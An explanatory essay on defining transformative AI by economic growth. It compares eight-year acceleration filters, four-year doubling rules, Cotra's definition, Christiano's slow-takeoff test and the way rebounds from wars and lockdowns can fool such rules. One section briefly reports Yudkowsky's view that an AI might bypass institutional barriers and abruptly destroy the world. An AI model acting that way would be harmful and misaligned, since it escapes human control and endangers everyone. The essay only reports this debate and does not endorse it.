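1. g(t, t + 7) ≥ 3.5 percent a year, so growth is fast.
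2. g(t, t + 7) − g(t − 7, t) ≥ 2 percentage points, so growth is faster than before.
3. y(t + 7) ≥ the highest y in any year up to t, so output ends above its earlier peak.

When several neighbouring years qualify, the start of fast growth is the year when a trend break best fits the data. Indonesia in 1967 is a clear example, with growth rising from −0.8 percent a year to 5.5 percent.

Between 1957 and 1992, 83 episodes of faster growth in 60 of the 110 countries met the criteria. A typical country had about a one in four chance of starting one in any decade. During these episodes, growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average, enough to leave output almost 40 percent higher after eight years than it would have been otherwise.

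The choice of window greatly affected the count. Five-year growth rates would have produced 125 episodes and ten-year rates only 37. The minimum growth rate mattered less, since raising it from 3 to 4 percent would have reduced the count from 90 to 68. Hausmann and colleagues call their settings "defensible, but admittedly arbitrary", which seems fair. People who argue about whether transformative AI means 20 or 30 percent growth sometimes leave the number of years vague, though it may matter more than the growth rate.

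The third condition is looser than Erdil and Besiroglu's previous-peak rule. It checks only the final level of output, and the growth rate still includes the recovery. If output per person fell from 100 to 70 and then climbed steadily to 101 over seven years, the economy would pass with growth above 5 percent a year, despite ending only 1 percent above its old peak. The condition excludes recoveries that only return to the old peak, as intended, but allows those that slightly exceed it.

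An eight-year window also does not guarantee eight years of growth. An economy could be flat for years, jump 21 percent in a single year, and then be flat again. If the jump falls in the middle of the window, the best-fitting line slopes upwards at 3.6 percent a year. The economy then meets all three conditions, so the rule counts a one-time rise in the level of output as a sustained acceleration.

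This happens in real data too. *A New Approach for Identifying Growth Accelerations* (Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the eight-year rule credits Zimbabwe with accelerations starting in 1968 and 2008, although both followed deep slumps and owed their growth to one or two strong years. The paper's alternative is the closest thing in this literature to an every-year rule. An episode lasts as long as annual growth stays above a country-specific threshold, which is the average of the country's mean growth rate and the standard deviation of its growth. The episode must contain at least eight years above that threshold, and output at the end must be at least as high as in every year before the start.

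They also let an episode continue through a dip below the threshold, as long as average growth over the dip and the periods on either side of it stays above the threshold. With a threshold of 25 percent, the economy that grew 60, 5 and 30 percent would keep its run going. An every-year rule for AI could include the same exception, so that one slow year wouldn't necessarily end a run.

With the new rule, Gootjes and colleagues count 134 accelerations in 110 countries between 1951 and 2023. They lasted 13.4 years on average, and 98 of them lasted ten years or more. India had one from 2003 to 2019, and Zimbabwe had none.

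Long windows help less when the data are wrong. Hausmann and colleagues repeated their analysis using World Bank figures instead of the Penn World Tables, the academic dataset they had started from. Of the 56 episodes they could compare, 46 appeared in both sources, though not always with the same starting date. Some of the others differed greatly, such as Haiti after 1990, which grew 12.7 percent a year in one dataset and shrank 5 percent a year in the other. The original list includes an acceleration in India in 1982, but Gootjes and colleagues found none there when they applied the same rule to newer data. Averaging over eight years reduces temporary errors but not errors that run in the same direction for the whole period, and a failure to count new AI services properly would probably persist in this way.

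### What happened after the fast years

Past accelerations suggest that several fast years are weak evidence that growth has changed for good. Hausmann and colleagues followed 69 of their eight-year episodes of fast growth for roughly another decade. Growth stayed at 2 percent a year or more in 37 cases and was positive but slower in 16, while output per person fell in the other 16. Only just over half therefore stayed above 2 percent, which is a low threshold for a country that had been growing at 6 or 8. Accelerations that began with a favourable shock from abroad, such as a jump in export prices, tended not to last. Economic reform was a better sign that growth would continue.

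A window of ten or fifteen years wouldn't have solved this. Jones and Olken report in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth* that growth "miracles" and "failures" are common even over periods that long, except in the very richest countries.

Berg, Ostry and Zettelmeyer (2006), in *What Makes Growth Sustained?*, studied how long fast growth lasts. Their growth spell begins when a statistical test detects an upward break in growth, after which growth per person averages at least 2 percent a year. It ends with a downward break to less than 2 percent, or when the data run out. The test requires a minimum number of years between breaks. With a minimum of five years, they found 139 upward breaks in 140 countries, and with eight years they found 76. They suspected that the shorter minimum picked up some business cycles and brief commodity booms, and that the longer one missed some genuine breaks, so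 they used both.

The spells lasted much longer in some regions than in others. With the five-year minimum and the stricter of the two significance levels, completed spells in sub-Saharan Africa lasted 5.7 years on average, and none of the 11 reached ten years. Completed spells in emerging Asia averaged 18.9 years, and five of the seven reached ten. Raising the minimum from five years to ten would therefore have excluded all of the African spells but only two of the Asian ones. Berg and colleagues also found that African spells tended to end in collapse, with output per person shrinking by 3 to 6 percent a year afterwards, while growth in Asia and the advanced economies slowed more gently.

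Another option is to stop asking whether an episode passes and to measure how much it added. Pritchett, Sen and colleagues (2013), in *Trillions Gained and Lost*, compare output at the end of an episode with what it would have been had the episode never started. If growth runs at g for N years and would otherwise have run at g*, the gain in the logarithm of output is

N × (g − g*).

If growth is judged by its total gain, speed and duration count equally, and a modest acceleration that lasts for decades can add more than a short burst. Compared with steady growth of 3 percent a year, one year at 30 percent leaves the world 26 percent richer, while ten years at 6 percent leave it 33 percent richer. A rule that required 30 percent growth in a single year would count only the smaller gain.

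The baseline growth rate, g*, is hard to choose. Pritchett and colleagues try the country's own earlier growth, the world average, and a prediction from the country's past growth and income. They prefer the prediction because fast growth usually fades. They estimate that a country that beats the average by one percentage point in one decade can expect to beat it by only about 0.4 points in the next. In India after 2002, growth was 6.29 percent a year, compared with a predicted 2.91 percent, a gain worth about $2.65 trillion at the time the acceleration began. If AI sped up growth across the whole world economy, there would be no other countries to compare it with. The world's earlier growth rate would be the obvious baseline, but people would argue about whether growth would have slowed without AI.

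They too require growth regimes to last at least eight years, because a change in growth that lasts only three or five years could easily be due to a business cycle or a drought.

### Noise at 3 percent and noise at 30 percent

All of these rules come from economies growing at about 3 to 10 percent a year, where noise is large compared with the changes economists are trying to detect. Suppose annual growth in a volatile country typically differs from its trend by 5 percentage points, independently from year to year. Average growth over n years then typically differs from the trend by about 5/√n points. Over one year that is 5 points, which would hide a 2-point speed-up. Over eight years it is about 1.8 points, so the speed-up is just about visible, which makes eight years a sensible window.

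If world growth reached 30 percent, seven more years of data would not be needed to rule out a temporary cause such as a drought. Since 1961, annual world growth has never strayed much more than 6 points from its average, and a year at 30 percent would be more than 26 points above it. Growth in rich countries is even steadier over the long run. Pritchett (2016) notes that Denmark's trend from 1890 to 1901 predicts its income per person in 2003 to within 3 percent. Gootjes and colleagues follow the same logic by using a country-specific threshold that is lower for economies that fluctuate less.

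Noise is one of the usual arguments for a long window, and this objection is right that it doesn't justify one at a 30 percent threshold. The objection is much weaker at low thresholds. World growth has passed 6 percent in several single years, including the rebound of 2021, but no decade since 1950 has averaged that much, so a 6 percent threshold does need a long window.

The objection also doesn't address whether the growth would last. Nigeria's output per person grew 7.3 percent a year in the episode that began in 1967, and then it fell. The early growth was real rather than a statistical fluke. An AI boom could also stop once AI had taken over the tasks it could do, and even a very precise measurement of the first year wouldn't show whether that was about to happen.

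The larger a level effect is, the more years it takes to distinguish from a permanent change in growth. No practical window would be long enough for the hundredfold rise in Erdil and Besiroglu's simple model. But a definition hardly needs to make that distinction, because a world a hundred times richer has been transformed whether or not it is still growing. The cases worth excluding are much smaller, such as a single jump of 30 percent followed by ordinary growth. Requiring three to five years of growth at close to the full rate would exclude them.

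## The view that output must complete a doubling

Requiring three to five years of fast growth excludes a single 30 percent jump in output, but the right number of years depends on the growth rate. Three years of 20 percent growth raise output by 73 percent, while three years of 60 percent growth quadruple it. A doubling rule instead fixes how much output must grow, so the time required varies with the growth rate. An economy growing 20 percent a year takes 3.8 years to double, and one growing 60 percent a year takes about a year and a half.

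A doubling would also matter even if growth then stopped, because the world would be producing twice as much as it does now. Supporters of the rule therefore don't have to work out whether fast growth is a one-time rise in output or a lasting acceleration. Statistical errors matter less too, since an agency whose figures are off by 3 percent will rarely be wrong about whether output has doubled.

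The rule still needs a time limit, because ordinary growth also doubles output eventually. A common choice is four years, which takes average growth of

2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 18.9 percent a year.

The growth doesn't have to be even, as these four-year examples show.

| Growth over four years | Output at the end (100 at the start) | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| 19% every year | 201 | Yes |
| 18% every year | 194 | No |
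| 30% in one year, 3% in three | 142 | No |
| 30% in two years, 3% in two | 179 | No |
| 30% in three years, 3% in one | 226 | Yes |
| 84% in one year, 3% in three | 201 | Yes |

At 30 percent annual growth, the rule requires three fast years. A single-year jump passes only if it exceeds about 83 percent, and few people would dismiss a jump that large as a blip. The second row is an awkward case for the rule, because an economy that grew 18 percent a year for decades would take 4.2 years for each doubling and so would never double within four.

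### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson used doublings to divide up economic history long before anyone used them to define transformative AI. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he described two million years of world output as a few long periods of exponential growth, which he called modes. Most of his 54 data points come from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who inferred early output from population, reasoning that income per person stayed roughly constant for most of history.

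Annual growth rates are almost useless over such a period. In the farming era, output grew by less than 0.08 percent a year, too little for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Doubling times are easier to compare. The doubling times here come from Hanson's preferred version of the model.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
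| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

In this version, an old mode x and a new mode y combine to give total output of

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where a controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. A large a makes the switch sudden, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson's best fit has a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other along.

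Each growth mode had a doubling time more than a hundred times shorter than the previous mode's. If the next mode brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A fixed window of several years would then be far too long, since output would double more than 20 times in the first year. The economy would satisfy a doubling rule within weeks, though confirming this would require statistics compiled just as quickly.

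The forecast deserves little weight. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message of June 1998, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version gives it in days and says that history only "weakly suggests" such a change. This range, from years to days, shows that the estimate depends heavily on how one fits a handful of past transitions. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry also implies growth of 11.6 percent a year, whereas output in the 1990s had a doubling time of 15 years. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the world was halfway through a slow transition, but growth has since slowed, and output now takes about 23 years to double.

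In Hanson's table, hunting and farming each lasted more than seven doublings before another mode of growth took over. A single doubling in four years would be a huge change but weak evidence that a new era of growth had begun.

### Cotra's definition and its condition

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 definition includes a doubling with a fixed time limit. It comes from a report she circulated as a draft, and she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were still in flux. The passage that nostramus quotes on Metaculus defines transformative AI as one or more software programs with "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution". If people used the software everywhere it would be profitable, she expects growth to accelerate tenfold, as it did over that period, to 20 to 30 percent a year. At that rate, the world economy would more than double by year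 Y + 4 if someone developed the software in year Y.

The doubling follows from the growth rate and is not a separate requirement. Over four years, output grows by a factor of 2.07 at 20 percent annual growth and 2.86 at 30 percent, so four is the smallest whole number of years in which output at least doubles across the whole range.

Cotra has also stated the definition in doubling times. In a podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan 2021), she said that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. That requires growth of 32 percent a year, slightly above her written range. An economy growing at 20 percent would meet the written definition but not the spoken one, though she was presumably giving a round figure.

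Her analogy is easy to see in doubling times. She puts growth at 0.1 percent a year before 1700, which doubles output in about 700 years, and at 1 percent after 1850, which doubles it in about 70. The Industrial Revolution would fail a test that required output to double within four years, but it passes one that requires output to double ten times faster than before. The four-year limit applies the same kind of comparison to modern growth.

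She told Filan that the definition deliberately left out what the AI would be like, so that people could discuss its effects without first arguing about whether it was a single program or could love. As a more concrete picture, she imagined a virtual worker that could do what a human does remotely, about as well, cheaply and quickly as the human. She thought such a worker would be sufficient for transformative AI and slightly more than necessary.

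Cotra's growth rate and four-year doubling both describe what would happen if the software were used wherever it was profitable, so the doubling need not ever happen. Governments might ban the software, firms might take decades to reorganise around it, or its owners might keep it to themselves. World growth could then still be 3 percent in year Y + 4, and the software would still count as transformative.

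This suits the purpose of her report, which estimates when someone could afford the computing power to train a transformative model. She therefore needed a property of the model that didn't depend on how quickly people adopted it. In the interview, she described a model that would double the economy within a couple of years "if you dropped it into the world today", with growth still accelerating afterwards. The word "today" also fixes the baseline. If weaker AI had already raised growth to 10 percent, a tenfold acceleration from that rate would mean 100 percent growth, and a model that was transformative by the standards of 2020 would no longer qualify.

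The drawback is that growth figures alone can't show whether such software exists. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly and the economy to respond slowly, as Moll and Imas do, could agree that transformative AI will arrive soon and still bet heavily against a doubling. A forecaster who wants to apply the definition to GWP has to assume that widespread use follows at once. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* makes this assumption. In its projection, output doubles between 2037 and 2040, so it dates transformative AI to 2037, when the doubling begins. The post also objects to the definition itself, arguing that what matters for planning is the point after which people can no longer do much about the risks from AI, which could come years before or after the software qualifies.

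### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Cotra's doubling is hypothetical, but in 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on actual world output. He wanted to clarify a debate about takeoff, advanced AI's shift from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. But AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) points out that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff had happened were usually ambiguous.

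Christiano replaced the categories with an order of events. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Even a slow takeoff would involve four years of growth averaging 18.9 percent a year, far faster than any growth in the post-war record.

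The word "complete" prevents the test from being met automatically. Any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year period, and output at least doubles over that period too unless it falls in the other three years.

| Year | Growth, abrupt path | Output, abrupt path | Growth, gradual path | Output, gradual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 10% | 110 |
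| 2 | 3% | 106 | 15% | 127 |
| 3 | 3% | 109 | 22% | 154 |
| 4 | 3% | 113 | 35% | 208 |
| 5 | 100% | 225 | 100% | 417 |

On the abrupt path, output more than doubles in the four years from year 1 to year 5, but only because that period includes the explosion in year 5. On the gradual path, output has already doubled by year 4. People on that path would have had several years of extraordinary growth in which to prepare, which is the difference Christiano cared about.

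For the same reason, AI Impacts requires the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling starts. If it only had to finish before the one-year doubling finished, the abrupt path would still count as a slow takeoff. Output rising steadily through year 5 would reach twice its level of four years earlier a few weeks before it reached twice its level of one year earlier. Under AI Impacts' requirement, output in a slow takeoff at least quadruples by the end of the first one-year doubling.

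Forecasters on Metaculus lean slightly towards a slow takeoff. In April 2025, 221 of them put the chance at 57 percent in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). In September, 45 forecasters put it at 61 percent in the eight-year version, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022).

A third question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020), is only about whether such a doubling happens by 2050, not whether it comes first. In October 2025, 92 forecasters put the chance at 43 percent. That is lower than the 57 percent for a slow takeoff, even though a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling. The figures are compatible if forecasters answer the slow takeoff question assuming that growth eventually becomes that fast, or if they expect some of those doublings after 2050.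 Judging by its title, the 2050 question would also count a doubling completed in a single year, so a yes wouldn't show that takeoff had been slow.

### Why gradual progress might skip the four-year doubling

Even if AI improves gradually, its effect on output could be sudden, because a small sector can grow very fast for years before it makes much difference to the total. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a reply to this worry that uses a simple case. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output.

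Four years before that, AI output was 1/81 of the human level. Over those four years, total output rose from about 1 to 2, or by a factor of about 2.2 if human output also grew at an ordinary 3 percent a year. So the four-year doubling comes first.

The result reverses if AI output grows much faster. With tenfold growth each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. Total output would have risen by about a quarter over the previous four years, and ordinary human growth would account for nearly half of that rise. In this model, takeoff is slow if AI output grows less than roughly threefold each year and fast if it grows more. The model is very simple, but it shows that steady exponential growth in AI can produce either a slow or a fast takeoff.

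Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the four-year doubling for a different reason. In a debate about the test (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said he expected growth of about 5 percent a year until an AI abruptly destroyed the world. He would accept the test if taking apart the solar system over a few days counted as the one-year doubling, and he was confident that no four-year doubling would come before it.

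Much of his argument is that regulation and slow institutions limit adoption, which keeps world output close to its trend whatever the technology could do. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when bureaucracy causes most of the delay. He thinks only an AI able to bypass those barriers would move output far off its trend, and that by then there would be no time for a four-year boom.

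Christiano expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, and to raise growth substantially in the meantime. Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems will come first but denies that they need to have a proportionate effect on the economy. The growth record doesn't settle this disagreement, which is about technology that hasn't yet had time to spread. If Yudkowsky is right, the doubling rule could miss an AI that changed the world more than anything in history, because the last published statistics would show 5 percent growth.

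### Testing the rule on 12,000 years of output

AI Impacts checked whether past accelerations were gradual in Christiano's sense. It took historical GWP estimates from Wikipedia, mostly from DeLong's dataset, and looked for each time output had doubled in n years without first completing a doubling in 4n years or less. It found two apparent cases.

Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no sign that it had previously doubled in 24,000 years or less. The second case is less certain because the estimates are so far apart in time. Late in the period before 10,000 BC, output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years, a third of the $1.8 billion needed to double. At that pace, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, so AI Impacts thinks an earlier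 doubling within 24,000 years is unlikely.

Both exceptions come from the period when farming was spreading, which is also where Hanson's model has its sharp transition. Hanson and AI Impacts both relied on DeLong's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If those estimates are roughly right, the change to industry followed Christiano's pattern but the change to farming did not. Two conflicting cases are little evidence of how abrupt a change driven by AI would be.

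A third case shows that a doubling rule needs a baseline. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. AI Impacts doesn't count this as an exception, because an earlier doubling fit within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. It also notes that output fell between 1100 and 1300. Part of the later growth was therefore a rebound. One commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* likewise dismisses the figure for 1350 as an artefact of recovery from various disasters.

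In the same series, world output in 1990 dollars fell from $39.6 billion in 1100 to $32.1 billion in 1300, then rose to $58.7 billion in 1500 and $77.0 billion in 1600. It took about 230 years to double from the low point in 1300, but about 520 years to double from the peak in 1100. A fall of less than a fifth more than halved the apparent doubling time because it lowered the level output had to reach and moved the starting date two centuries later.

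Today a pure rebound could double world output only if output had first fallen by half, whereas a 23 percent fall would allow a rebound of 30 percent in one year. Without a baseline, the doubling rule is therefore safer than the one-year rule. It still isn't completely safe, particularly for single countries, which can lose half their output in a war. A smaller fall would be enough if the rebound were combined with new growth. If output dropped from 100 to 60 and then reached 120 within four years, it would have doubled while ending only 20 percent above its old peak.

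A previous-peak rule can fix this. Write Y(t) for output in year t. A four-year doubling would count only if

Y(t) ≥ 2 × the highest Y in any year up to t − 4.

In an economy that never shrinks, this requirement is the same as the ordinary four-year doubling. If output falls from 100, it must still reach 200, however far it fell. Neither Cotra's definition nor Christiano's test states this requirement, although a careful reader would probably assume it.

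### Counting the total and dropping the speed

To win on growth in his bet with Bryan Caplan, Holden Karnofsky needs output to reach four times its 2024 level by the end of 2044, which is two doublings in 20 years. Because the baseline is fixed, a rebound from a crash can't help him unless output goes on to reach that target.

The bet requires a much lower growth rate than Cotra's definition does. The world economy would only have to match its growth rate in 1964, the highest in Maddison's post-war series, but it would have to do so for two decades. According to Caplan, Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history. The post-war boom supports this belief, since world output took 34 years to quadruple after 1950.

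Some critics of growth-based definitions would drop the speed requirement. They argue that AI could change who holds power and which values prevail while the economy grew by only 1 percent a year. If that continued for 150 years, output would grow to 4.4 times its starting level, slightly more than Karnofsky requires, without ever doubling within four years. The world could still end up as different as it would after a short growth explosion. This is a fair objection to treating fast growth as the only sign of a transformation.

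Total growth is a poor substitute, however, because it would count too much of the past as transformative. The same critics point out that the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, the full span of the Industrial Revolution by some datings, and grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. On total growth alone, the computer age has surpassed the Industrial Revolution, and the software that contributed to it might already count as transformative. Cotra's comparison of growth rates excludes the computer age, because thirtyfold growth over 80 years is about 4.3 percent a year, only around four times the rate she gives for the period after 1850.

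## Which rules mistake rebounds and other spikes for transformative growth

Many economies have already grown by 20, 50 or even 80 percent in a year for reasons unrelated to AI, such as recovery from a lockdown or war, the discovery of oil, or very large companies moving their tax residence there. A definition of transformative AI should exclude all of these cases, and some of the rules do this much better than others.

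The table applies four tests to twelve episodes: one year of growth at 15 percent, one year at 30 percent, three years at an annualised 15 percent, and a doubling of output within four years. Each test has two versions, one without a baseline and one that measures growth from the highest output reached by the time the window opened.

| Episode | Headline growth | Final output against the previous peak | Tests it passes |
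|---|---|---|---|
| United States, third quarter of 2020 | 33.1%, annualised | −3.5% | One year at 15% and 30%, without a baseline, if an annualised quarter counts as a year |
| United States, second quarter of 2021 | 12.2% on a year earlier | +0.8% | None |
| United Kingdom, second quarter of 2021 | 23.6% on a year earlier | −3.3% | One year at 15%, without a baseline |
| India, April to June 2021 | 20.1% on a year earlier | −9.2% (on the same months of 2019) | One year at 15%, without a baseline |
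| United Kingdom, third quarter of 2010 | 2.9% on a year earlier | At least 2.6% below | None |
| Germany, 1946–50 | 17% a year | −38% | One year and three years at 15%, without a baseline |
| Japan, 1945–53 | 10% a year | +1% | None, though output doubled in eight years |
| Kuwait, 1991–94 (output per person) | 51%, 31% and 9% | −53% | All four, without a baseline |
| Libya, 2012 | About 87% | About −7% (on 2010) | One year at 15% and 30%, without a baseline |
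| Ireland, 2015 | About 25% | +25% | One year at 15%, in both forms |
| Guyana, 2020–24 | 20% to 63% in every year | More than five times as high | All four, in both forms |
| United States, 1941–43 | 17% to 19% in every year | +64% | One year and three years at 15%, in both forms |

None of the nine recoveries passes any test that measures growth from the previous peak. Ireland, Guyana and wartime America weren't recovering lost output in the same sense, so that baseline doesn't exclude them, and a rule needs another clause to do so.

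### One recovery at 33, 12 and 1 percent

American output fell 9 percent in the spring of 2020 and rose 7.4 percent in the summer, when businesses reopened. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter of 2020* (2020) gave the summer's growth as a headline annualised rate of 33.1 percent, which is above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Output was still 3.5 percent below its level at the end of 2019.

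BEA (2021) later revised that figure to 33.8 percent, and put output in the second quarter of 2021 at 12.2 percent above its level a year earlier. By then the US economy was 0.8 percent larger than before the pandemic, according to ONS (2021), the British statistical office. The same recovery therefore produced growth of about 34 percent, 12 percent or less than 1 percent, depending on the period measured and the baseline.

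Annualising would have been even more misleading in Britain, where output fell 19.6 percent in the spring of 2020 and rose 17.4 percent in the summer. At an annual rate, the summer's growth was 90 percent, even though the economy was still about 8 percent smaller than before the pandemic.

Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes the annualising but not the rebound. The answer can also change when the data are revised, and these revisions were large because the economy had been in such an unusual state. Pound Sterling Live's *Big Upgrade to UK GDP Growth for Q2* (2021) reports that British growth in the year to the second quarter of 2021 was first estimated at 22.2 percent and then at 23.6 percent. Later data in FRED's *National Accounts*, a series on the statistics site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, put it at 25.7 percent. Revisions alone would have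 changed the answer from no to yes for a question with a 25 percent threshold and no baseline.

The recovery was hard to measure partly because the ONS had to estimate how much education British children had received at home. It changed its method for counting remote lessons, which lowered its estimate of output during the school closures and made the recovery afterwards look steeper. Someone measuring growth from the previous peak could have ignored the change, because output was still below its level at the end of 2019, by 4.4 percent in the first estimate and 3.3 percent in the second. Both figures are far below a threshold for transformative growth.

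India had the deepest slump of the three. The National Statistical Office's *Estimates of Gross Domestic Product for the First Quarter (April-June) of 2021-22* (2021) put growth at 20.1 percent, after a fall of 24.4 percent a year earlier. That left output 9 percent lower than in the same months of 2019. Before adjusting for inflation, growth was 31.7 percent, so this quarter, during India's second Covid wave, would have qualified as explosive growth under a question that left out both the baseline and the word "real".

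Growth in some components was far more extreme. Passenger traffic on India's railways rose 5,560 percent after falling 99.5 percent the year before, but was still roughly 70 percent below its 2019 level. The National Statistical Office noted that some of these growth rates were "unduly high due to the low base". This low-base effect is the reason for using a previous-peak rule.

Ordinary recessions don't cause this problem, because output doesn't fall far enough. After the British recessions of the mid-1970s, the early 1980s and 2008–09, year-on-year growth peaked at 4.9, 4.6 and 2.9 percent, according to FRED. The 2008–09 recession was the deepest of the three but had the weakest recovery.

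World output often does not fall in an ordinary recession. Kose, Sugawara and Terrones (2020), in *Global Recessions*, count four global recessions between 1950 and 2019, in 1975, 1982, 1991 and 2009. They define a global recession as a fall in output per person together with broad weakness in trade, industry and employment. Total world output fell only in 2009. In the other three recessions it grew more slowly than the population, so there was no lost output to recover. Rebound growth near 15 or 30 percent requires a disaster that stops people from working, such as a lockdown or a war.

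### The question about an American growth record

The Metaculus question about a new American growth record before 2030, which Manifold copied, originally set a threshold of 13.4 percent annualised growth in one quarter. An edit changed this to 8.7 percent growth over a year. About eighteen months later, the economy grew at an annualised 33.1 percent in one quarter, about two and a half times the original threshold. Under the original wording, that quarter would have resolved the question as a yes, even though American output fell that year.

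The edit fixed the window but did not specify the baseline. It also left room for dispute, because the BEA publishes two figures that fit the new wording fairly well. The change from one calendar year to the next was −3.4 percent for 2020, while the change from the same quarter a year earlier was 12.2 percent in the second quarter of 2021, well above 8.7. The phrase "percent change from preceding year" matches the heading of the BEA's calendar-year table, so no was the right answer. But the question's background gives the record low as −3.9 percent "in the second quarter of 2009", which is a quarterly figure, and someone who had bet on yes could have cited it to dispute that answer.

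Even when growth is measured over calendar years, the rebound from a deep enough slump could set the record. Averaging the quarters in FRED's series, British output was about 8.6 percent higher in 2021 than in 2020, but still almost 3 percent below its 2019 level. An American slump and recovery of the same size would have fallen just short of the 8.7 percent record, and the rebound from a slightly deeper slump would have exceeded it.

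The background lists 8.7 percent, reached in 1950, as the highest American growth rate since 1930, but growth was at least 17 percent in each year from 1941 to 1943. A question about the all-time record would need a much higher threshold.

In January 2025, 149 forecasters on Metaculus gave the question a 20 percent chance of resolving yes. This is hard to interpret as a forecast about AI. Some forecasters presumably expected a boom, but those who expected another pandemic, or a financial collapse followed by a quick recovery, would also have had reason to raise their estimates.

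### Why a longer window doesn't exclude recovery from a war

Requiring several years of fast growth excludes some war recoveries. By the World Bank's figures, Libya's output halved in 2011, during the civil war, and rose by about 87 percent in 2012 as the oil fields reopened. Other published estimates for 2012 exceed 100 percent, enough for a one-year doubling. Output then shrank in 2013 and 2014, so average growth over the three years was very low.

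Kuwait's recovery lasted longer. Iraq invaded in August 1990, and its forces set fire to the oil wells. Shehabi's *An Extraordinary Recovery* describes how the country recovered within two years and went on to produce more oil than before the war. According to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Kuwait*, which republishes World Bank data, output per person rose 51 percent in 1992 and 31 percent in 1993. It more than doubled in the three years from 1991 to 1994, an annualised growth rate of 29 percent. This satisfies every test in the table if no baseline is applied.

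Even a rule that averages growth over ten years can count a rebound as transformative growth. In Maddison's annual estimates, German output grew by 12, 18, 17 and 19 percent in the four years after 1946. By 1956 it had tripled from its 1946 level, an annualised rate of almost 12 percent. A world economy that grew at that rate for ten years would pass the higher of the two Metaculus thresholds for the ten-year average of world growth, which is 10 percent. Yet German output in 1956 was only about 3 percent above its 1944 peak.

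Japan's rebound was similar but slower. Its output halved in 1945 and then grew by nearly 10 percent a year for eight years, again by Maddison's estimates. By 1953 it had more than doubled since the end of the war, but was only 1 percent higher than in 1943.

These recoveries lasted so long because the slumps were so deep. If output falls to a fraction r of its old peak and takes n years to get back, the annualised rate of growth on the way up is

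(1/r)^(1/n) − 1.

After a fall of 23 percent, a full recovery over five years averages 5.4 percent growth a year, too slow to be mistaken for a growth explosion. After a fall of two thirds, it averages 25 percent a year over five years, or 11.6 percent over ten. A longer window therefore excludes recoveries from mild disasters but can still count recoveries from the worst ones. A doubling rule has the same weakness, as with the doubling after 1300.

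West Germany lost about two thirds of its output between mid-1944 and mid-1945 but kept its factories, according to *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008). In 1944 the Allies began to bomb power stations, synthetic fuel plants and railways, so coal could no longer reach the industries that needed it. West German coal production in 1947 was still only 52 percent of its 1938 level. In 1948, industrial capacity was 13 percent higher than in 1936, but total output was 64 percent of its 1938 level. Once coal and transport recovered, output could rise very quickly without much new investment.

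Economists have never agreed on when West Germany's postwar recovery ended and new growth began. West German output grew by nearly 8 percent a year between 1950 and 1959, and FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Germany* shows it doubling over those nine years. One explanation is that Germany was catching up with Britain by moving people off farms and giving workers more machinery. Another is that defeat and occupation broke up the cartels and interest groups that had held the economy back. A third is that Germany was still recovering from its collapse in 1945.

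Eichengreen and Ritschl favour the third explanation over simple catching-up. If a shortage of capital had been the problem, then under the standard growth model capital per worker should have grown about three times as fast as output per worker. But the West German capital stock grew by only 6 percent a year, more slowly than output. Most of the extra growth must therefore have come from using existing people and machines better, and Eichengreen and Ritschl attribute much of that to the reversal of the wartime collapse.

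This dispute is a good reason to prefer a numerical baseline to a clause that just excludes "recoveries". To apply such a clause to West Germany in 1955, a judge would have had to settle a question that economic historians were still arguing about in 2008. Under a previous-peak rule, the judge only has to compare two numbers. The rule measures new growth imperfectly, but both sides can work out the answer themselves. The same applies to the eight-year filter from growth economics, whose third condition is also a comparison with an earlier peak.

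### How far back the peak goes

A previous-peak rule works only if the record is long enough to contain the peak. In FRED's series, which goes back to 1970, Kuwait's output per person has been below its peak for half a century, and it was more than twice as high in 1971 as in 1993. But the 1993 figure was 41 percent higher than in 1989, the last full year before the invasion, so someone who took 1989 as the peak would wrongly conclude that this was more than a recovery.

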